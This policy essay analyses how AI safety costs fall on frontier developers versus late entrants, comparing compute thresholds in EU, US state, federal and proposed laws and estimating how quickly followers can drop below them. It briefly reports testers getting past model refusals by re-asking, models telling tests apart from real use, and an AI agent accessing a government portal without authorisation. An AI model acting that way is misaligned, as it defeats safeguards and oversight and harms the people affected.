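# Sharing the burden of AI safety between early frontier developers and late entrants

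## What is being shared out, and among whom?

Making an advanced AI model safe takes money and time, and the companies that build such models do not share this burden equally. A few frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, are the first to reach each new level of capability and face its dangers. They do much of the early research on those dangers and are subject to laws written with the largest models in mind. Other companies reach the same level months later, often more cheaply, and can read whatever the first ones published.

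An early developer is a company among the first to reach a given level of capability. A late entrant is one that reaches that level after others have, whether it is a new company or an old one catching up. The dispute is over how to divide the burden of safety between the two.

### Compute, thresholds and weights

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need nearly four months to perform 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training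 GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers like to use training compute because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. They set a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties begin. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released three years after GPT-4, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the estimate is so close to the threshold that a small error could mean the newer model is covered too.

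A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model, or publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can run and alter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both kinds, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users benefit from open weights because they can run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not being withdrawn. But releasing the weights permanently removes the developer's ability to monitor use, ban abusers or take the model back. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still gives some protection, which lasts only until someone with the weights trains the refusals out.

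### Why safety knowledge resembles a public good

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether people who do not pay can be excluded. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues set out the four combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Oil is a private good because it is used up and its owner can keep others from using it. Ocean fish are also depleted by use, but nobody can keep others from catching them. An academic journal is a club good because it can serve any number of readers, but its publisher can exclude those who do not subscribe. The eradication of a disease is a public good because one country's benefit takes nothing from another's and no country can be excluded.

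It is hard to get people to contribute to such goods because they can free-ride, which means taking a benefit that others' efforts produce without bearing a share of the burden. The philosopher Tim Juvshik illustrates this with a city subway in *AI Has a ‘Free Rider’ Problem*. Everyone gains from having a subway, and each person's fare is small, but each does better still by skipping the fare while the others pay, and if everybody skips it, there are no trains.

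Once a company publishes a method for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, ten companies can use it as easily as one, and the company that paid to develop it cannot charge the others. Economists call the others' gain a spillover. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on safety because each pays for its own work while much of the benefit goes to others.

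AI safety is not a pure public good, because a company can keep a safety finding to itself. It may have a good reason to do so, since some safety work also makes models more capable, and publishing it spreads both benefits. A low risk of catastrophe is closer to a pure public good than the knowledge that helps bring it about, because nobody can keep that low risk secret or sell it. Public goods are also sometimes provided despite free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for a group whose members gain so much from a good that they will provide it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but the term might also apply to a large developer that needs its own models to behave well.

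### What the burden consists of

The safety burden has three parts, and they can fall on different companies.

Compliance is the burden of meeting rules. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions have started turning some of these practices into law. A company under such a law has to write a framework and keep to it, whether or not its staff think this is the best use of their time.

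Part of the burden is research into what is dangerous and what helps. Before releasing new models in 2025, several companies tested them and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies added safeguards. Somebody had to invent those tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use. A test can therefore miss a dangerous capability, so researchers have to keep looking for better tests.

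Holding back a model means giving up speed or sales. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved security customers. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Attackers would pay for that ability, but so would many harmless customers whom OpenAI has not approved. This part of the burden is the hardest to measure, because it involves no payment and the motives are often mixed. Epoch AI observes that leading labs hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so a developer that counted every delayed release as a sacrifice for safety would overstate how much it had given up for that purpose.

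A late entrant whose model is below a compute threshold can avoid compliance costs and still spend heavily on safety research. An early developer can comply with every rule without withholding any of its models. Who bears the burden may therefore depend on the kind of burden.

### Three complaints under one name

The word "free-riding" covers at least three complaints about late entrants, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

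*Using others' research without paying.* A late entrant that copies a safeguard method from a published paper ends up with a safer model, which benefits the public and takes nothing away from the early developer. The harm is that companies spend less on research when they expect rivals to get the results for free. The remedy is to fund the research, for example through a levy on developers or public funding, and leave the results open for all to read. Charging for access would discourage developers from using the results, which everybody should want them to do.

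*Relying on others' restraint.* In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter could not be enforced, and development continued. Juvshik points out that a company that ignored such a pause would gain ground on its rivals and still benefit from the safer development their caution produced. Renewed calls to slow down in 2026 faced the same problem.

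A pause would achieve little if a rival paid its share of the cost but went on training. Restraint therefore needs a rule that holds all competitors to the same limit at the same time. Juvshik concludes that the rule must carry penalties and apply across borders, since labs abroad could otherwise free-ride on a national law. Such a rule would be hard to establish. The Paris climate agreement, which he uses as a comparison, is voluntary, and the United Nations cannot enforce it.

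*Leaving out safety to undercut competitors.* Here the late entrant saves money by not adopting the safety methods that others use, and sells for less. The evidence for this is only suggestive. When AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models for their skill at cyberattacks, safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The models were also cheaper to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

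The figures cannot show that the price difference comes from spending less on safety, and AISI does not claim that it does. A more efficient model or a thinner profit margin would produce the same pattern. DeepSeek's model also got less far in the attack. The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, is stronger than the measurements below support, at least on capability. The article also points to a gap in the rules, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

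If undercutting happens, the fitting remedy is a minimum standard that every developer must meet before release, regardless of how much it contributed to safety research. A fee for using that research would make matters worse by discouraging its use, when the complaint is that the companies undercutting others already use too little of it.

### Who is early and who is late

In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, ranked the labs by its index of general capability. Anthropic and OpenAI led, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. In November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was then second, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The firm was revising its tests during the autumn, so scores from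 the two months are hard to compare, but Google rose from seventh among the labs to first in about ten weeks before Anthropic overtook it.

The order also depends on the capability being measured. According to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table for 16–22 November on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. In the separate table for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), Claude Fable 5.2 came first and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth, one place above an OpenAI model. The best Chinese model in the overall table was only 22nd. These rankings reflect users' preferences, and many of the differences are within the margin of error, but tests with set tasks also suggest that the order varies by capability. *Evaluating Recent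 Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark covering eleven fields from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering.

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on general capability, with Meta close behind. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek follow. A rule that named the early developers would soon be out of date, so rules would instead have to attach duties to a model or a capability when someone reaches it.

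The best measurements of how far followers trail the leaders compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is only an approximation, because OpenAI and Google have published weights too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI measured the gap using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the one it is catching up with.

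AISI looked only at cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Later results appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Published | Capability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | about 3 months |
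| May 2026, Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| July 2026, AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open-weight and closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch's measure of the gap in general capability grew slightly, while AISI's measure of the gap in cyber skill had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. AISI also warns that the closed models of April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen, and nobody knows yet how soon open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but that it was still well short of the strongest closed American models.

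The general figures are probably too low. Makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks, and closed labs do not always release their best work. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests can overstate it if the company hosting an open model runs it badly. A general gap of six to eight months would fit this evidence better than four. Even so, if only the leaders adopt a safeguard, a model of similar ability may be available without it in less than a year.

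That leaves three questions about how to divide the burden. Which developers do the rules bind, and are those the right ones? Who should pay for safety research, and who should bear the loss when cautious developers give up sales and speed? And does a late entrant owe anything for research that it used but never asked for?

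## Which developers do current and proposed laws bind?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are already in force. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's that take effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia has announced a law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill in the US House of Representatives. Anthropic, whose models any such law would cover, has published a rival proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026).

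Most of these laws combine a compute threshold, which identifies models that might be dangerous, with a financial test, which exempts companies that could not easily afford to comply.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for new models since August 2025 | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
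| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, in part 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus outside audits of large developers |
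| Australian AI Standards | Announced; bill expected early 2027 | Developers of the most sophisticated models, with no threshold yet | Safety framework, independent evaluation, incident reports, security |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers set by revenue and spending | Reports for all; framework and audit for the middle tier; licensed verifiers for the top tier |
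| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also have $500 million of yearly AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research | Safety framework, risk reports, independent evaluation, security |

### The European Union

The EU is the only government in the table that puts duties on developers well below the frontier. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers who release their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties but must still meet the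 ones on copyright and training data.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or the public at large. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The open-weight exemption does not apply to these models.

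The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A developer above it can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not dangerous enough to warrant the stricter duties, and the Commission can designate a model below it for those duties because of what the model can do or how many people use it. A late entrant that stays below the threshold therefore can't be certain of avoiding the stricter duties in Europe.

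Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, uses far less.

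The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, but it also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A late entrant that launched a similar model in September 2025 had to comply immediately. This favours early developers only slightly, because the extra time does not cover their newer models. OpenAI got two more years for GPT-4 but none for GPT-5, which it launched five days after the duties began.

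### Three state laws built alike

California acted first in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the state's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The California threshold is ten times the EU's, and GPT-4 would fall well below it.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A new AI lab owned by a conglomerate with revenue above the threshold is therefore large from its first day, even if none of that revenue comes from AI.

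Every frontier developer, large or not, has to publish a transparency report with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the report's contents, including the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Every developer must also tell the state within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and include the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports.

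The penalties also differ by developer size. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large frontier developers that break the rules face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That fine does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even if they break the law by never publishing their transparency reports.

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different and covered some models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment that became law in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both states now require transparency reports from all frontier developers and yearly frameworks from large ones that also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, as Future of Privacy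 Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes. A developer that revises its framework after changing a model has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only US law that requires AI labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes it as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of laws with shared scope and definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the disclosure and whistleblower rules for large developers start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028. Illinois has the same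 72-hour limit as New York for incident reports, and a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the three laws together work much like a national standard because developers release their models nationwide. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Because the states agree on the threshold, a late entrant below 10^26 FLOP is outside all three laws.

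### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaces their single financial test with two, which divide developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of every tier below them.

*Frontier developers* are all developers, whatever their size, of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They would have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

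*Large frontier developers* have also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. These are totals for the three years, not yearly figures, and they include affiliates. A developer in this tier would have to:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements;
- hire an independent auditor each year to check that it has followed the framework;
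- send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models;
- register with the government and pay a fee.

*Very large frontier developers* are those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government, to report on them at least every six months.

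An auditor checks each year whether the company followed its framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework itself is good enough. If a framework promised ten tests and the company ran all ten, it would pass the audit even if the tests were poor, provided the framework met the federal minimum. A verifier could object to the tests themselves. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it planned to fix the problem, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

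Under the bill, a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A very useful model could therefore pass with more risk than a less useful one, and two verifiers who agreed about the danger might disagree about the benefits.

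In all three tiers, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the ordinary rules.

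The bill would give more time to companies that already qualify as large developers. A developer that qualifies on the day the bill becomes law would have a year to publish its framework and arrange an audit, while one that first qualifies two years later would have 90 days. The later developer could, however, prepare before it qualifies and read the frameworks that others have already published.

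### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 has only one tier. It covers developers that build models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

The "or" in Anthropic's rule matters as much as the lower compute figure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. A lab with billions from investors that gives its models away could stay in the bottom tier indefinitely, because it has almost no revenue. Under Anthropic's rule, its spending alone would be enough to include it. However, Anthropic's rule would exclude a company above the compute line with modest revenue and spending. The FRONTIER Act would require at least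 transparency and incident reports from that company if it had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic's proposal would require covered developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Developers would also publish a risk report every six months and certify each year that they have followed their own safety framework. An independent evaluator would review the risk report and publish its disagreements. Anthropic leaves open how a government should block a dangerous model, and offers options ranging from fines to bans on further releases.

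In October 2026 Anthropic began circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report, does not give the thresholds for which developers the draft would cover. According to the report, the draft's main power would let the government, with a judge's approval, block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without first going to a judge, and the developer would then have to challenge the order.

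### Plans and pledges without thresholds

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government promised mandatory rules for developers of the most sophisticated models, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal without authorisation in June. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six duties. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks, and update their practices as standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Despite the paper's title, they are not yet law, and the government expects to introduce the legislation only in early 2027. It has not decided how to identify the most sophisticated models. The rules could cover or exclude a lean late entrant, depending on whether Australia adopts the American threshold,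 the European threshold, or a test of what a model can do.

The US government has also relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. No court can enforce the accord, and it covers only the companies that signed it. These include most of the leading American labs but none of the Chinese companies close behind them.

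### Four developers under each rule

Four invented companies show how differently these rules can apply to developers. For simplicity, all their revenue comes from AI, all their spending is on AI research and development, and each company's yearly figures have not changed for three years. All four offer their models in Europe and the United States.

| | Leader | Newcomer | Follower | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
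| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 10^24, added to an open-weight model of 2 × 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $10 million | $800 million | $30 million |
| Yearly AI spending | $15 billion | $2 billion | $300 million | $20 million |
| **What it owes** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | All duties | All duties | Basic duties only | Nothing as a model provider |
| California, New York, Illinois | All duties | Transparency and incident reports | Nothing | Nothing |
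| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Bottom tier | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anthropic's framework | All duties | All duties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Australia | Almost certainly covered | Probably covered | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The Leader owes every duty in every jurisdiction. Its duties overlap, so it could, for example, write one safety framework for California and reuse most of it in New York and Illinois. But it would still need to meet the shortest deadline for each duty, and under the FRONTIER Act it would pay for an auditor and a verifier.

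The laws differ most in how they treat the Newcomer. It has trained a model as large as many of the leaders' and spends $2 billion a year, but the state laws treat it as a small company because it sells so little. The FRONTIER Act would do the same at first, because the Newcomer's revenue over 36 months is $30 million, below the Act's $50 million threshold. If sales rose to $20 million a year, the 36-month total would eventually pass $50 million, and the Newcomer would have 90 days to produce a framework and arrange an audit. In California, its revenue could grow to 50 times the present level before it had to write a framework. The FRONTIER Act would therefore be stricter than the state laws on a well-funded newcomer, but only once the newcomer's revenue passed the $50 million threshold.

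The FRONTIER Act can also be more lenient than California's law. Suppose a company earned $600 million a year, trained a model just above 10^26 FLOP, and spent $300 million a year on AI. California's law would classify it as large, but its three-year spending of $900 million would keep it in the FRONTIER Act's bottom tier.

The Follower has the fewest obligations relative to its size. It earns 80 times as much as the Newcomer and could afford a safety team, but no American law or bill described here would apply to it. It trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its revenue is over California's $500 million line, but revenue counts only for developers above the compute threshold, and the Follower would have needed more than twelve times as much compute to reach it. European law would still require documentation, a copyright policy and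 a summary of the training data. It would not require testing whether the model can help someone build a weapon unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

The Modifier has no duties as a model developer under any of the regimes that have thresholds. In Europe it would become responsible for the altered model if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but it has used only 10^24. The original developer keeps its duties, but it can't undo the Modifier's changes to the weights.

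American law is less clear about modifiers who start from a bigger model. Suppose the original had taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. This could mean that the Modifier has trained a frontier model and owes transparency and incident reports, even though it did less than one per cent of the work. The bill could also be read to cover only developers that have themselves used more than 10^26 FLOP, in which case the Modifier still owes nothing. The second reading seems closer to the bill's purpose, because the first would impose federal reporting duties on thousands of small businesses and hobbyists. The Department of Commerce or a court would have to decide.

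Emergency orders are a partial exception. By default, an order suspending a model would also apply to any model made by altering that model's weights, no matter who made it. But the order would bind outsiders only if they knew of it and acted together with the developer or its affiliates, so it might not bind someone who independently modified a downloaded copy.

### Who can move the thresholds

The Follower's position could change if governments adjusted their thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

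The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Department of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The same clause would require the official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities pose a catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for a dangerous model, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could not do so. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a developer like the Follower.

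Anthropic proposes reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year. It accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense, but it does not explain how one would work. As written, its framework would leave the Follower out too.

### Where Congress stands

No federal law on frontier AI had passed by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, which its sponsors divided into 11 bills so that fewer committees would handle each one. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act.

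The midterm elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also reports, citing Politico, that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Either way, she would have to reintroduce the bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

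The largest change concerns state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own rules on how AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version, which would keep state laws that are more protective. She has not released the full text, so the three tiers may also change.

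Industry groups would prefer a single national rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

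This argument may matter more to the Follower than the exact size of any tier. The original bill would probably have prevented states from extending their safety rules to developers below 10^26 FLOP, while Trahan's new version would probably allow it.

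## Do compute thresholds miss late entrants as training gets cheaper?

Models below a fixed compute threshold get more capable every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If it is 3, a capability that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP this year will take 10^26 next year, and a developer that matches it then will fall outside the American laws.

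Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little compute to catch up. The lab can invent better methods and data of its own, reproduce the leading labs' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead of the leading labs, and the other two ways mainly help late entrants.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and each passing year has the same effect as increasing both. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. This estimate covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not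 post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at performance on tasks. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = s × ln(compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, s is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated s from families of Meta's Llama models, each built in the same way at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

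The weak point is s, the yearly saving factor, which rests on only twelve models. Estimates range from 1 (no saving) to 50, and two generations of Llama give 4 and 20. The paper also excludes distilled models, which makes sense for isolating the effect of better methods but omits one of the late entrants' main shortcuts.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured catch-up more directly. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For each score, it draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any model before them. The data run from 2023 to 2025 and include distilled models. The compute needed to reach a score falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of nearly 60 on a weighted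 average of the lines.

The higher figure depends heavily on one line. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the line for a score of 45 falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. This is partly because it starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less estimated compute, a gap too large to come from one week of progress in training methods. Without this line, the weighted average drops to about 25× a year. The paper's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2× and 200×. A critic in the comments agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up, but pointed out that newer models may be tuned harder to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time they answer.

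DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The author predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. Checking this prediction could have tested the estimate, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index so much that 65 was the top score of any model in November 2026. Current scores therefore can't show whether the prediction was right.

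None of these figures comes from experiments near the legal thresholds, and the saving may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs by training small models of each. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the newer design was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains to two design changes, so progress may come in jumps. Its largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, and extending the results to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving by a factor of only 2.2 a year.

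An Epoch AI author who worked on some of these estimates guesses a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, with a likely range of 2 to 50. A factor between 6 and 20 seems reasonable for catch-up, but the evidence is too weak to justify writing any particular number into law.

### How soon a follower can escape

Suppose a leader first reaches a capability with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To match it with less than 10^26 FLOP, a follower needs a threefold saving, which takes ln 3 / ln k years, where k is the catch-up efficiency. Getting below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires a thirtyfold saving, which takes ln 30 / ln k years.

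| Catch-up efficiency (k) | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 37 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 16 | 5 months | 15 months |
| 60 | 3 months | 10 months |

The calculation assumes that k stays the same from year to year and is as high for the largest models as for smaller ones. It also assumes that the follower knows the best methods available and that the leader did not waste compute. Waste can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Some of that gap reflects DeepSeek's better methods, but Meta may also have used more compute than Llama needed.

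How soon a follower can match the leader with compute below the threshold also depends on the size of the leader's run. If the leader used 10^27 FLOP, a follower would need 15 months to get below 10^26 FLOP at a catch-up efficiency of 6.

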